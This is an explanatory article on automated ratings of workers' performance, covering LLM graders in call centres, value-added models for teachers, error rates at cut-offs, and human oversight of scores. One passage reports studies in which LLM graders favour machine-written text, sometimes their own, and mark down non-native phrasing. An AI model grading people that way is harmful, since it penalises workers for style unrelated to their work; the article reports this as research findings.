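# Automated ratings of people's performance: human oversight and the pressure that scores create

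## What it means for a machine to rate a person's performance

Automated performance rating is the use of software to grade people's work. A call centre may run every recorded conversation through a language model and give each agent a mark out of 100. A school district may use pupils' test results to estimate a teacher's effect on them, and a delivery firm may rank its drivers by punctuality. Managers then use the ratings to coach people, or to decide whom to pay more, promote, move or dismiss.

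Rating people's performance by machine is one part of *algorithmic management*, which *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025) defines as the use of software to fully or partly automate tasks that human managers traditionally carried out. The software need not include AI. Call centres had automated many of these tasks by the late 1990s. Programs routed the calls, set the pace and recorded the conversations, while supervisors still judged how well the agents did (Pannini and Benassi, 2026, *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules*). A language model can now read the whole conversation and judge the agent's performance too.

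### An invented call centre

An invented call centre has 1,000 agents. An *LLM grader*, a large language model instructed to score work against written criteria, marks the transcript of every call, and the system combines the marks into one score per agent. The scores average 75, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 10. If they follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of the agents score between 65 and 85. Any agent who scores below 60 gets a *flag*, a notice to management that puts the agent forward for possible dismissal. Sixty is one and a half standard deviations below the average, so about 67 agents are flagged.

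Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar, who work at Observe.AI, describe how the company's system rates call center agents in *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026). The model receives a transcript and a list of questions, such as whether the agent greeted the customer or acknowledged the customer's concern. It answers each one yes or no, with a confidence score from 0 to 100, and drafts coaching notes on what went well and what to improve. At Co-op Legal Services in Britain, a system running on an OpenAI model checks more than 50 aspects of each call and sends managers a pass or fail, according to bdnews24's *Co-op Legal Services uses AI to score every customer call* (2026), which relays reporting by the Guardian.

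A *score* is any number, grade, rank or label that a system gives to a person's work, so the Co-op's "fail" is a score, as is a 58. The *criterion* is what the score is designed to reward, such as calls closed per hour, problems solved or politeness. Somebody has to choose it. Sean Minter, chief executive of the vendor AmplifAI, says in 1to1 Media's *AI makes the case for QA overhaul* that his clients set their own weights for measures such as customer satisfaction and productivity, and can change them at any time. He also says that the agent with the shortest calls may have the worst satisfaction ratings. So if a manager changes a weight, an agent could be rated a top performer in March and a middling one in April for identical calls.

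The *cut-off* is the score below or above which something happens to the person, here 60. Test designers call it a cut score, and the National Academies note in a glossary that a test may have several, which sort people into more than two categories. A *high-stakes score* is one that affects pay, promotion, dismissal or *placement*, meaning assignment to a school, course, training track, post or shift. This term also comes from testing, and the Ohio University glossary defines a low-stakes test as one with only minor or indirect consequences. Whether a score is high-stakes depends on how it is used, so a 58 that triggers a flag would not be high-stakes if it only appeared on a dashboard that no one but the agent could see.

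A *reviewer* is the human who examines a score before or after it affects someone. *Human oversight* is the broader term for all the arrangements that let people understand, check, overrule or stop an automated system. Under the European Commission's text of Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and halt the system. They must also stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. If a reviewer receives 67 flags and confirms them all without opening a transcript, the cause may be automation bias or a lack of time, and the records would look the same in either case.

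*Gaming* is raising a score without improving the work it is meant to measure. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues tested whether graders over-reward a show of sympathy. They took real transcripts and changed the agent's "I understand" to something like "I am so incredibly sorry to hear that", without changing how the customer's problem was solved. If a grader does over-reward sympathy, an agent can get a better score just by sounding more sympathetic.

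### Past work, future work, and the purpose of a rating

People can check a rating of finished work against the record, but they can't check a prediction of future work until that work is done. If the grader marks an agent down for failing to confirm a customer's address, someone can read the transcript to see whether she did. Most decisions about people depend on a forecast, however, even when the score contains none. If an agent scores 58 for last quarter's calls, dismissing her makes sense mainly if her next calls would have been just as poor, and nobody can find that out once she has gone. Promotion requires a larger inference, because it treats a high score for answering calls as evidence that someone can lead a team.

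Engineers use "predict" both for rating finished work and for forecasting future performance. Market Business News' *AI feedback helped some customer service agents in a workplace study* covers a field experiment at a US software company in which Abdulhalim, Kim, Ofek and two co-authors built a model to "predict" a customer's satisfaction rating from the call's transcript, speaking patterns, interruptions and length. The model still rates finished work, by estimating an opinion that the customer may never have given.

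The same experiment also used ratings to coach agents. Some agents received only the company's usual coaching, while others could also open a dashboard with daily feedback, in some cases shown next to their team's average. Making the feedback available had little overall effect. Agents who chose to look at it improved, but they improved less when the dashboard included the comparison with colleagues. This is modest evidence that such feedback helps, because the agents who looked may already have been more motivated, and improvement was measured by the model's own predicted rating.

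People tend to give higher ratings when the ratings will be used to make decisions about those being rated. Jawahar and Williams pooled 22 studies of human appraisals in 1997, with a combined sample of 57,775, and found that ratings for administrative purposes such as pay or promotion were about one-third of a standard deviation higher than ratings for development or research. In the invented call centre, that is 3.3 points. If human supervisors raised every agent's mark by that much, the number of agents below 60 would drop from about 67 to about 33. An LLM grader has no working relationship with the agents that might make it lenient, and its input doesn't include the purpose of the marks unless someone adds it to the instructions. Whether this makes the grading more rigorous or just less merciful depends on how good the marks are, and human ratings also contain plenty of error.

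A tool meant for coaching can easily end up being used to make decisions about staff. The Co-op says that its tool makes no decisions and exists solely to support staff, while the Guardian reports that managers use the data to evaluate employees. Both can be true, but the second probably matters more to an agent with a string of fails. ITPro's *California bans firing by 'robo boss'* describes a harsher case, in which current and former Meta staff allege in a lawsuit that the company included keystroke monitoring and dashboards of AI usage, among other things, in the ranking used to choose people for layoffs.

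### How common automated rating is

The broadest figures come from Milanez and colleagues' survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries. The OECD's summary of the survey, *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, gives the share of firms with at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers as 90% in the United States, 81% in France, 78% in Germany and Spain, 76% in Italy and 40% in Japan.

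The OECD attributes these high totals to its broad definition. The survey asked about 15 uses of software, and a firm counts toward the 90% even if it only uses a program that allocates work schedules. A narrower group of tools evaluates workers by setting targets, rewarding good performance, sanctioning poor performance or keeping a leaderboard. About 90% of firms in the United States also have such tools, compared with an average of 35% in the four European countries (from 27% in Italy to 40% in France) and 11% in Japan. Across all six countries, 23% of firms use software to reward good performance and only 14% use it to sanction poor performance.

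According to *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections*, a response by TUAC, the trade unions' advisory committee at the OECD, 55% of the American firms surveyed monitor workers' conversations and communications, compared with 6% in the European countries and 8% in Japan. The invented call centre would therefore be unusual in a European economy as a whole, but not in its own industry. Pannini and Benassi surveyed more than 700 British call-centre workers in November 2025 and found that 81.3% of the agents in telecoms and finance had their voices recorded constantly, typically with sentiment analysis, software that classifies the emotional tone of what people say.

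In the OECD survey, 60% of managers said that the tools improved the quality of their decisions, which they attributed to more information, greater speed and more autonomy. American managers commonly thought that the tools reduced bias, while managers in Europe and Japan were more likely to see no effect or an increase. Nearly two-thirds of managers who used the tools had at least one concern. The most common was unclear accountability for a wrong decision (28%), followed by difficulty understanding the software's logic and inadequate protection of workers' health (both 27%). Nearly 90% said that their firm had some safeguard, such as guidelines or audits, but the OECD adds that researchers have not yet established which safeguards work.

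The survey records only managers' opinions. Nobody checked whether the decisions had improved, and a manager who receives more information is likely to feel better informed even if the information is bad. The answers also predate the call-scoring products of 2026, so they are a poor guide to how many firms now use a language model for grading.

### The case for and the case against

Advocates of automated scoring first point to how few calls manual review covers. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues say it typically covers under 5% of calls, and describe it as slow to scale and subject to inconsistency and evaluator bias. An agent whose two worst calls happen to be in the sample looks worse than she is, and scoring every call removes that bad luck. It also makes it easier to spot recurring problems and the training that would fix them, which is part of the rationale that Pannini and Benassi report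 from British call centres.

The second claim for automated rating is that it is consistent. An automated grader applies the same questions to the night shift and the day shift, whereas two supervisors may differ and one supervisor may have favourites. Milanez and colleagues list greater consistency and objectivity among the potential gains. Adams-Prassl, in *Regulating AI at Work*, a set of proposals for tighter rules, accepts that AI can help managers to classify and interpret information quickly. But a consistent grader can still be inaccurate. If it marks down a particular accent, it will do so every time, and with full coverage the error will affect every call with that accent.

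Automated rating can also save money. Manual review takes many hours of trained evaluators' time, and software can review the other 95% of calls without hiring anyone. The saving isn't guaranteed, though. In every country in the OECD survey, high cost was the leading reason firms gave for not having such tools.

Critics' first objection is that the criteria are too narrow. A short call may mean that the agent solved the problem quickly or that she rushed the customer off the phone, and a score that rewards short calls rewards both. Adding criteria helps up to a point, but even a list of 50 questions about a call leaves out anything its writers didn't think to include.

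Pannini and Benassi, who interviewed union representatives in eight British call centres, heard more complaints about opacity than about anything else. Some of the representatives' colleagues had seen their scores fall without explanation after sentiment analysis was introduced. Developers and managers assured staff that the software analysed only the technical content of a conversation, but many representatives suspected that tone or accent counted too. The representatives said that sentiment-related measures can affect up to 40% of variable pay. Many managers also seemed to have a limited understanding of how the scoring worked. Adams-Prassl adds that when an employer buys the system from outside, responsibility is spread along the supply chain and becomes harder to assign to anyone.

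The third objection is that automated ratings put pressure on workers. The OECD's *AI and work* summarises surveys in which 62% of finance workers and 56% of manufacturing workers who reported AI-related data collection said that it increased the pressure on them to perform. In the same surveys, four in five workers who used AI thought it had improved their performance, so workers are not hostile to AI in general, and using it is a different experience from being monitored by it.

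Advocates and critics often argue about the same feature, such as complete coverage. Advocates value it, but one Co-op worker objected to it, contrasting occasional listening for compliance with the monitoring of "absolutely every word that you say". The two sides have more room to agree on correcting scores. Pannini and Benassi found less negative feeling where workers could challenge a score and a manager could change it, though employers who allow challenges may treat their staff better in other ways too. California lawmakers have taken up the point with a new law that bars employers from relying solely on software to dismiss or discipline anyone.

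### From one score to the next

In the invented call centre, this process is a loop. Agents take calls, and the grader scores the transcripts. The cut-off produces 67 flags, and the reviewer decides how many of them end in dismissal. The agents who remain notice who has left, guess at the reasons, and change how they handle calls. These changes may not be improvements. *When an AI Judges Your Work* (Almog, Lippman and Martin, 2026) reports an online experiment in which people who knew that an AI would evaluate them produced more work, but of lower quality for a given quantity. The grader then scores the transcripts of the changed calls.

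Suppose the average then rises from 75 to 78. Dismissing all 67 flagged agents would raise it to about 76.4 even if the remaining agents handled calls as before. The other 1.6 points could come from better service or from agents learning which phrases the grader rewards. The average alone doesn't show how much each contributed, but the next round of flags will still be based on those scores.

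## How a score is computed and how often it is wrong

Whether the 67 flagged agents deserve their flags depends on how the software computed their scores. Most workplace scores are counts of activity, statistical estimates that adjust for circumstances, or grades from an LLM, and a company may combine all three.

### Counts of activity

A count is the simplest score. The phone system logs when each call starts and ends, and a program counts the calls and divides by the hours worked. An agent who closes 48 calls in an eight-hour shift scores 6 calls per hour. If she is logged in for 480 minutes and spends 400 of them on calls and notes, the software reports the other 80 as idle.

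The sums are rarely wrong, but they may be a poor measure of performance. Those 80 minutes could include an empty queue, a crashed computer and a trip to the toilet as well as any slacking, and a simple log records them all the same way. Six calls an hour might be slow for password resets but very fast for disputed bills. Failing to solve a problem can even raise the count, because the customer calls back and somebody closes a second call.

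Some of the missing context may already be in the company's records. *Tool-Aware Planning in Contact Center AI* (2026) describes a contact-centre database that holds timestamps, the reason for each call, and events such as transfers, escalations and resolved issues. With data like that, a company could limit comparisons between agents to calls of the same type, though this would not account for differences in difficulty within each type.

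### Statistically adjusted scores

An adjusted score compares a person's results with the results that others would probably have had in the same circumstances. The best-known example is the *value-added model*, which estimates a teacher's effect on pupils' test scores. A simple version is a regression, an equation fitted to the records of every pupil in a district:

this year's score = constant + *b* × last year's score + *c* × background + teacher's effect + error

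or, in symbols,

*y*ᵢ = *a* + *b p*ᵢ + *c x*ᵢ + *t*ⱼ + *e*ᵢ

Here *y*ᵢ is pupil *i*'s score this year, *p*ᵢ is the pupil's score last year, and *x*ᵢ stands for background facts such as family income. *t*ⱼ is the effect of teacher *j*, which is the same for every pupil in the class, and *e*ᵢ is everything else that affected the pupil's score. Suppose pupils who scored 50 last year and have similar backgrounds average 54 this year. A pupil in this group who scores 57 is 3 points above the prediction, and the teacher's raw estimate is roughly the average of these gaps across the class.

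A small class can produce a large average gap by luck, so many versions shrink the estimate towards zero, more so when there are fewer pupils. Suppose teachers' effects have a standard deviation of 2 points and the prediction errors for individual pupils have one of 8. A teacher whose pupils beat their predictions by 3 points on average would be credited with 1 point if there were 8 pupils and 2.5 points if there were 80.

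Education Next's *Sizing Up Test Scores* sets out three problems with judging schools and teachers by test-score gains. First, a test result depends partly on luck, such as a distraction or a fortunate choice of questions, and luck on both tests affects a gain. Second, gains may have causes other than the teacher. In the equation, anything that affected the whole class and isn't among the background facts is counted in *t*ⱼ, such as a good teaching assistant or a building site outside the window. Third, there is no firm basis for comparing gains between pupils of different ability. Going from 20 to 25 may take more or less teaching than going from 80 to 85. The model also leaves out whatever the tests don't cover. Teachers in Houston went to court over scores from a model of this kind.

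A call centre could use the same method by predicting each customer's satisfaction from the type of call and the time spent on hold, then scoring the agent on the difference between actual and predicted satisfaction. This would be fairer than a simple average to an agent who kept getting customers with lost parcels, but only if the model took lost parcels into account.

### Marks from an LLM grader

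An LLM grader needs no equation, but people still make many of the decisions. They write instructions that specify what the model is marking and on what scale, and then they write the criteria. The criteria can be yes-or-no questions like Observe.AI's, a format that also appears in *Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification* (2026).

The model generates its answer by *sampling*, which means computing a probability for each possible next word, or piece of a word, and drawing one. A setting called temperature controls how often it draws less likely words. At a temperature of zero, the same transcript nearly always gets the same mark, while at higher settings a borderline call may pass in one run and fail in the next.

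A program then combines the answers. Suppose the invented call centre asks 20 questions about each call and gives 5 points for every yes, so a call with 16 yeses scores 80. An agent's quarterly score is the average over all her calls. Unless the company weights the questions differently, an agent loses the same 5 points for forgetting to say goodbye as for failing to verify a caller's identity.

A grader that works from a transcript has no record of the agent's tone of voice or of what happened after the call, including whether the refund she promised arrived.

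### How many of the 67 flags are right

*Reliability* is the share of the variance in scores that reflects real differences between people, and it ranges from 0 to 1. If it is 0.7 in the invented call centre, where the scores have a standard deviation of 10 and a variance of 100, lasting differences between agents account for 70 of the variance and luck for 30. If no agent's real level changes, the company can estimate reliability by correlating the agents' scores in one quarter with their scores in the next.

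Luck matters a lot even when the software grades every call, because calls in the same quarter share conditions such as a faulty product or a bad run of shifts. Easy and difficult customers should nearly cancel out over the thousands of calls an agent might take in a quarter. But the shared conditions last for months, so grading more calls from the same quarter doesn't remove their effect.

Now take the agent who scored 58. Her *true level* is the score that she would average over many quarters. People with very low scores are more likely to have had bad luck than good, so the best estimate of her true level is closer to the average than her score is:

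75 + 0.7 × (58 − 75) = 63.1

That estimate has a standard deviation of 10 × √(0.7 × 0.3), or about 4.6. If scores and true levels both follow bell curves, the chance that she is truly below 60 is about 25%, so a manager who dismisses her for being below the line has about a 75% chance of being wrong about her true level.

The same calculation for all 1,000 agents gives these rounded numbers:

| | Truly below 60 | Truly 60 or above |
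|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 25 | 41 |
| Not flagged | 11 | 922 |

More than 60% of the flags are wrong, even though the company flags only about 4% of the agents who are above the line. It also misses about 30% of those who are below. All three figures describe the same system, so an "error rate" means little unless it is clear what it is a percentage of.

Most of the 41 are still not good agents. The average true level of all the flagged agents is about 61, far below the company's average of 75. The mistakes would do little harm if a flag led only to extra training, but they do serious harm if it leads to dismissal, because someone can then lose her job over the difference between 59 and 61.

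If the company averaged four quarters of scores, and each quarter's luck were independent of the others, reliability would rise from 0.7 to about 0.9. The number of flags would fall to about 44, of which 29 would be right and 15 wrong, and about 7 agents below the line would go unflagged. But an agent who was new and struggling last spring would have those scores counted in the average for a year.

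Value-added models have the same weakness. In *Error Rates for Measuring Teacher and School Performance Using Value-Added Models*, Schochet and Chiang (2010) estimated how often systems based on these models would misclassify upper elementary teachers when comparing them with the district average. With three years of data, the chance of wrongly singling out an average teacher and the chance of missing one who really differs from the average were each about 25%. With one year of data, both rose to about 35%. The overall false positive and false negative rates among all teachers who could be misclassified were lower, between 10% and 20%. These figures come from formulas and simulations because teachers' true effects are unknown. They cover only errors caused by noise in the estimates, so they would be just as high if the tests measured exactly the right things.

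### How closely LLM graders match experts

*Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (AlGhamdi, 2026) distinguishes *agreement*, where the machine and an expert give similar marks, from *consistency*, where the machine gives the same work the same mark twice. Consistency is now easier to achieve than agreement. In *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026), three leading models each marked 165 assignments five times at a temperature of zero, with test-retest reliability of at least 0.97.

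That 0.97 isn't comparable to the call centre's 0.7. It measures how consistently the grader marks the same transcript, so it doesn't account for which customers the agent happened to get. A vendor that quotes the first number to a buyer who wants the second makes its scores look much more reliable than they are.

Agreement between machine and human marks varies widely. AlGhamdi cites a review by Emirtekin of 49 studies in which correlations between the two ranged from 0.38 to 0.95. On 20 handwritten exam papers from AlGhamdi's own computer graphics course, Claude's marks correlated with his at 0.97, with an average error of 0.85 marks out of 20. But he was the only human grader, the exam included multiple-choice questions, and Claude did worst on the drawings. He concludes that the system can assist instructors but isn't ready to replace their judgement in borderline cases, which matter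 most at a cut-off.

Corsi and colleagues ran a harder test on 761 psychology assignments from three British universities. The best single model's rankings correlated with the official marks at 0.67 at Cambridge, but only 0.43 at Manchester Metropolitan and 0.46 at Nottingham. No model or set of instructions was best at all three. Giving the models the university's full marking criteria didn't improve any of them, and made one noticeably worse. Because results varied so much between universities, an employer has reason to be wary of accuracy figures that a vendor measured on another company's calls.

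The study closest to call-centre work is *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026), in which experts and a language model rated people's skill at conflict resolution and project management from their conversations. The two experts agreed only moderately, with a kappa between 0.45 and 0.64 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). The model agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with each other. This supports replacing an expert with a model, but the moderate agreement gives some reason to doubt that either rates people accurately.

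#### Harsh and lenient graders

A correlation shows whether two graders rank people in a similar order, but not whether one is much harsher. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models mark 977 Portuguese essays on a scale of 0 to 1,000. The models' correlations with the human marks were similar, from 0.47 to 0.56, but the most lenient model averaged 30 points above the human marks and the harshest 189 below. On a set of English essays that two trained people had both marked, the two people's averages differed by about 1% of the scale, while those of the harshest and most lenient models differed by 15% to 33%.

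With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the essays passed under the human marks but failed under one harsh model. Sunkavalli then corrected the model's average using 100 human-marked essays. These wrongful fails dropped to 10%, but wrongful passes rose to 16%, so more than a quarter of the essays were still on the wrong side of the pass mark. The human marks came from online practice platforms and contain errors. Sunkavalli also added the correction test after registering the study's plan, and the paper is a preprint by a single independent researcher. Still, *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) also found that most models marked consistently high or low, although their errors were often within the range of human disagreement.

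Harshness can also change as soon as a company updates its model. Sunkavalli tested five model changes, and all of them shifted the marks. The largest shift was 133 points, or 0.74 of a standard deviation in the human marks. In the invented call centre, a shift of the same relative size would lower the average from 75 to 67.6 and raise the number of flags from 67 to about 224, even if agents handled every call the same way.

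#### Marks that bunch in the middle

The models in Corsi and colleagues' study also avoided extreme marks. When human marks for two assignments differed by 10 points, the models' marks differed on average by only 2.5 to 3. Assignments with official marks below 50 received nearly 12 points too many, and first-class work, which in Britain means 70 or more, received about 12 too few. If a call-centre grader pulled scores towards 75 as strongly, an agent whose calls deserved a 45 would get about 67 and never be flagged.

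Adding a fixed number of points to every mark can correct a grader that is too harsh overall, but it doesn't spread out marks that are bunched together. Corsi and colleagues also tried stretching the marks to match the spread of human marks. That restored the distribution, but it also enlarged the errors, and the average mark ended up further from the official one than after the fixed correction alone.

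Averaging several models doesn't help much either. All three erred in the same direction on 63% of the assignments, compared with the 19% expected if their errors were independent. The models also agreed with one another most at Manchester Metropolitan, where they agreed with human markers least. A company that sees three graders give an agent the same low mark may therefore mistake something closer to a single opinion for three independent ones.

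#### Style, and a taste for machine-written text

LLM graders can also reward writing style over content. Corsi and colleagues examined 33 features of writing, such as word count, sentence structure and vocabulary. Across the three universities, human marks were reliably associated with 5 of these features, while the models' combined mark was associated with 20. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that two openly available models marked essays down for informal language and non-native phrasing. An agent who learned English as an adult might be marked down for the same reason, because a transcript keeps her phrasing even though it removes her accent.

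Language models can favour machine-written text over text written by people. In experiments by Laurito and colleagues (2025), language models chose between two descriptions of the same product, one by a person and one by a model. They picked GPT-4's descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, while human judges picked them 36% of the time. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed the data to see whether each model also had a special preference for its own writing. The estimated extra preference was about 2 percentage points and could easily have been zero, so the models in that data seemed to favour other models' writing about as much as their own.

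Studies of hiring find more self-preference. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) found that models preferred résumés they had written to equivalent ones written by people, even after controlling for quality. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write cover letters for the same candidates and 9 of them score the applications. Some models rated their own letters higher, by up to 0.22 points on a ten-point scale when they also saw the candidate's CV, and at least one showed no preference for its own. In the worst pairing of writer and evaluator, about 2 of 25 well-qualified candidates lost out because of which model had written their letter. Pagan and colleagues attribute most of this to stylistic cues that many evaluators reward, which fits Żatuchin's view that evaluators largely share the same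 preferences.

*Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) comes closer to rating employees than studies of choosing products or job applicants do, because it concerns feedback that teaching assistants wrote as part of their work. Compared with human raters, a language model rated the assistants' feedback lower and feedback from a language model higher. In a call centre, such a bias is most likely in emails and chats, where an agent who writes her own replies could score below a colleague who sends a chatbot's drafts.

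### Human ratings are unreliable too

A machine's errors are a reason to prefer human ratings only if human ratings are better. Corsi and colleagues cite earlier research on British psychology degrees, which found that the correlation between first and second markers ranged from 0.47 to 0.93 across compulsory courses. By that standard, the best model at Cambridge did about as well as a second human marker, while the models at the other two universities fell slightly short.

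Ratings at work may be harder to agree on, because colleagues see different parts of a person's job. In *Understanding the latent structure of job performance ratings*, Scullen, Mount and Goff (2000) analysed ratings of nearly 4,500 managers, each of whom had seven raters, including two bosses, two peers and two subordinates. Having two raters of each kind let them separate the effects of the manager's performance, the rater's position in the company and the rater's personal tendencies. Mount and colleagues had argued in an earlier analysis that two peers agree with each other no more than a peer agrees with a boss. If so, a manager's rating depends heavily on which individuals fill in the form.

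Other researchers dispute this. *Rater Source Effects Are Alive and Well After All* argues that bosses, peers and subordinates differ as groups in how they rate people. *Rater source factors represent important subcomponents of the criterion construct space* argues that these differences may reflect equally valid perspectives on the same person, not simply bias. For example, a subordinate may know that someone shouted at staff to get a report finished, when the boss has seen only the report. An LLM grader that perfectly imitated the boss would miss that information.

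Human reviewers in a call centre also lose accuracy by hearing only a small sample of calls. Suppose a supervisor listens to 10 of an agent's calls in a quarter and marks each exactly as the software would, and the agent's call scores have a standard deviation of 15 points. The luck of which 10 calls she picks would lower reliability from 0.7 to about 0.57. Software that grades every call avoids that loss, but it can't correct for a harsh grader or a bad quarter.

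The fairest comparison may be with trained people who share a standard. On one set of English essays in Sunkavalli's study, a trained human marker wrongly failed 4% of the essays, judged against a second trained marker, while the typical uncorrected model wrongly failed 66%. But few supervisors are trained as examiners, and a company that compares its new grader with an ideal supervisor will underestimate the improvement over the supervisors it actually has.

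### Errors that averaging leaves in place

Averaging reduces errors that point in different directions. In the invented call centre, luck adds an error with a standard deviation of about 5.5 points to a single quarter's score. Averaging four independent quarters reduces this to about 2.7, because random error shrinks with the square root of the number of measurements.

If one agent always works on cancellations, where customers are angrier and scores run 6 points lower for the same quality of work, her score will still be 6 points too low after four quarters. Reliability calculations count this as a real difference between agents because it shows up every quarter. The company would see a steadier score and might reasonably but wrongly trust it more. Having the grader mark each call ten times wouldn't help either. Sunkavalli found that repeated marking made the models' scores more stable but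 no closer to the human ones.

A company could find persistent errors like these by asking experienced supervisors to mark some calls without seeing the software's scores. It could then check whether the software was harsher than the supervisors, overall or in particular queues.

A wrong criterion is harder to find, because the supervisors may be using it too. If none of the 20 questions covers whether the customer's problem was solved, supervisors who apply the same list will agree with the grader, and the company will conclude that the grader is accurate. To discover the omission, the company would need evidence from outside the scoring system, such as how many customers call back within a week. Some of the 25 agents who are "truly" below 60 might have the fewest repeat calls of all the agents.

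## How a score turns into a decision about a job or a place

The harm an error does depends on how the company uses the score. In the invented call centre, one agent might score 59 and another 61. With a reliability of 0.7, there is about a 41% chance that the agent on 59 is really the better one. Both will probably get much the same advice if only a coach sees the scores, but the agent on 59 may lose her job if the line for dismissal is 60.

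### Routes from a score to a consequence

With a *fixed cut-off*, a one-point error makes no difference to an agent on 75 but may decide the outcome for an agent on 60. If the grader became one point harsher towards everyone, about 14 more agents would fall below the line. The delivery company DoorDash, for example, requires couriers to keep an average of at least 4.2 stars over their last 100 customer ratings, according to its *Dasher Ratings Explained*. Employers can also apply a cut-off to salaried staff, as Washington, DC, did when it dismissed teachers with low ratings.

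A company can also *rank* its agents and promote the top 20 or lay off the bottom 50. The agent who scored 61 ranks about 26 places above the agent who scored 59. Near the average, where scores are more crowded, a two-point difference is about 80 places. Ranking protects agents from a grader that is equally harsh to everyone, but an agent can drop down the list just because her colleagues improved.

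A *forced quota* requires managers to give a fixed share of staff a low rating. With a 5% quota, the cut-off is about 58.6 and neither agent gets a low rating. With a 10% quota, it is about 62.2 and both do. If every agent then improved by 5 points, the fixed cut-off of 60 would flag about 23 people instead of 67, but the 10% quota would still produce 100 low ratings. If one agent gains a point by luck and leaves the bottom 100, someone else takes her place. Many quotas would also be hard to apply fairly across teams. If each team of ten must give its worst performer a low rating, the agent on 61 may get one in a strong team while the agent on 59 avoids one in a weak team.

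Scores can also determine who gets which shifts or tasks. Suppose 1,000 agents choose shifts in order of score, and there are 930 daytime shifts. An agent with a score of 61 ranks around 920th and gets one of the last daytime shifts, while an agent with a score of 59 ranks around 946th and works nights. If night-time callers are angrier and the same quality of work scores 3 points lower, the agent on nights will find it hard to get back to days. A small scoring error in one quarter can therefore lower her scores in the next.

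Workers may not know whether their ratings affect the work they are offered. DoorDash warns couriers that they may lose "certain opportunities" as well as their account if their rating falls below the minimum. In *Rideshare Transparency* (2024), ride-hailing drivers said they believed ratings affected the trips they were offered, but they couldn't prove it because the companies don't disclose how they allocate trips.

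A *pay formula* can spread the cost of errors more evenly. If the call centre pays a bonus of £10 per point, every one-point error costs £10, and the agent on 59 gets £20 less than the agent on 61. Some formulas are much steeper. In *Scale dichotomization reduces customer racial discrimination and income inequality*, Jun and colleagues (2025) analysed 69,971 observations from a home-services platform. Workers with lower average ratings received a smaller share of the revenue from their later jobs, according to the Rotman School of Management. Non-white workers averaged 4.72 stars and white workers 4.79, according to The Journal of Blacks in Higher Education's *How Different Rating Systems Affect the Racial Earning Gap in Gig Work*. Non-white workers' ratings were thus 1.5% lower, and their pay for the same work was 9% lower.

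The pay gap closed when the platform replaced its five-star scale with a thumbs up or down. Customers then rated 95.4% of non-white workers' jobs and 95.9% of white workers' jobs positively. Murray, writing for Rice University's business school, notes that 85% of customers had been giving five stars under the old scale. Almost all the differences in workers' averages therefore came from the other 15%, so a slight prejudice among them could have a large effect on pay.

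Finally, a language model can turn the scores into a written summary for a manager, who may never see the numbers. If the model's instructions describe any score below 60 as "a concern", the summary will flag an agent who scored 59 but not one who scored 61, and a manager who sees only the summary can't tell that two points separate them. Including both scores and their margin of error would do less damage, but would make the summary less convenient to read.

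### A ladder of influence

How much harm a cut-off does also depends on what people do after a score crosses it. A score can have anything from complete control over a decision to no formal role in it:

| Influence of the score | What happens to the agent on 59 |
|---|---|
| It decides alone | The system ends her contract automatically |
| It decides unless someone objects | Her dismissal takes effect after ten days unless a reviewer stops it |
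| It is the main evidence | A manager decides, but has little to go on except the score |
| It is one item among several | A manager considers the score along with transcripts, repeat calls and the agent's own account |
| It is used only for coaching | The agent and her coach see it, and nobody who decides about jobs does |

A company's written policy may call the score one item among several, but if managers follow the score in 66 of 67 cases, it probably has much more influence than the policy suggests. In the earlier calculation, about 41 of the 67 flagged agents were truly at 60 or above, so a reviewer with good independent evidence should reject more than one flag.

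A score can also influence some decisions more than others. The call centre might allocate shifts automatically by score but require a full hearing before dismissing anyone. An agent who resigns after losing her daytime shifts would leave without a hearing.

#### How scores gain influence without anyone deciding that they should

One way is through *workload*. Suppose a reviewer has 40 hours a quarter to examine 67 flagged agents, or about 36 minutes for each, which is enough to read several transcripts. Then a vendor update makes the model grade more harshly, and the number of flagged agents rises to 224, as in the earlier example. The reviewer now has less than 11 minutes for each. The policy hasn't changed, but she has little time to look at anything besides the score.

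Careful review is expensive. New York City's Local Law 52 would require Uber and Lyft to justify removing drivers. The city's budget office estimated that handling about 2,000 claims a year would take 170 workers, including 105 lawyers, and cost $23 million, or about $11,500 per claim, according to Legal Newsline's *Will NYC get to veto Uber, Lyft decisions on drivers?*. A company's own reviews should cost less than a city government's, but the figure helps explain why employers would be tempted to economise on them. A court has blocked the law, and Law360's *Unions Urge 2nd Circ. To Back Reviving Uber, Lyft Driver Law* reports that unions have asked an appeals court to lift the block.

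*Default settings* determine what happens to flags that busy reviewers don't get to. Agents keep their jobs if an unreviewed flag expires, but are dismissed if it takes effect. Whoever configures the software may not realise that choosing between these settings is a decision about employment policy. A default can also be a label that the manager sees before forming a view. Talent Signal, a product from the payroll company Rippling, examines new employees' first 90 days of work and labels each employee "high potential", "typical" or "pay attention" (Carrier Management, 2025). Managers can respond with a thumbs up or down. This takes far less effort than writing an assessment, and a manager with no firm opinion has an obvious reason to agree.

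The third way is *reuse of coaching data*. When a company has to cut 50 jobs quickly, the coaching dashboard may contain the only number it has for every agent. That number may be fine for coaching but too crude for dismissals, since a coach might want a harsh grader that picks up every small fault. Lauren Hicks, a lawyer who represents employers, says in Bloomberg Government's *How to Use AI for Annual Job Reviews While Reducing Bias Risks* (2025) that companies use appraisals to decide on promotions, pay, bonuses and layoffs, so a biased appraisal can affect all of these decisions.

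### Star ratings on ride-hailing apps

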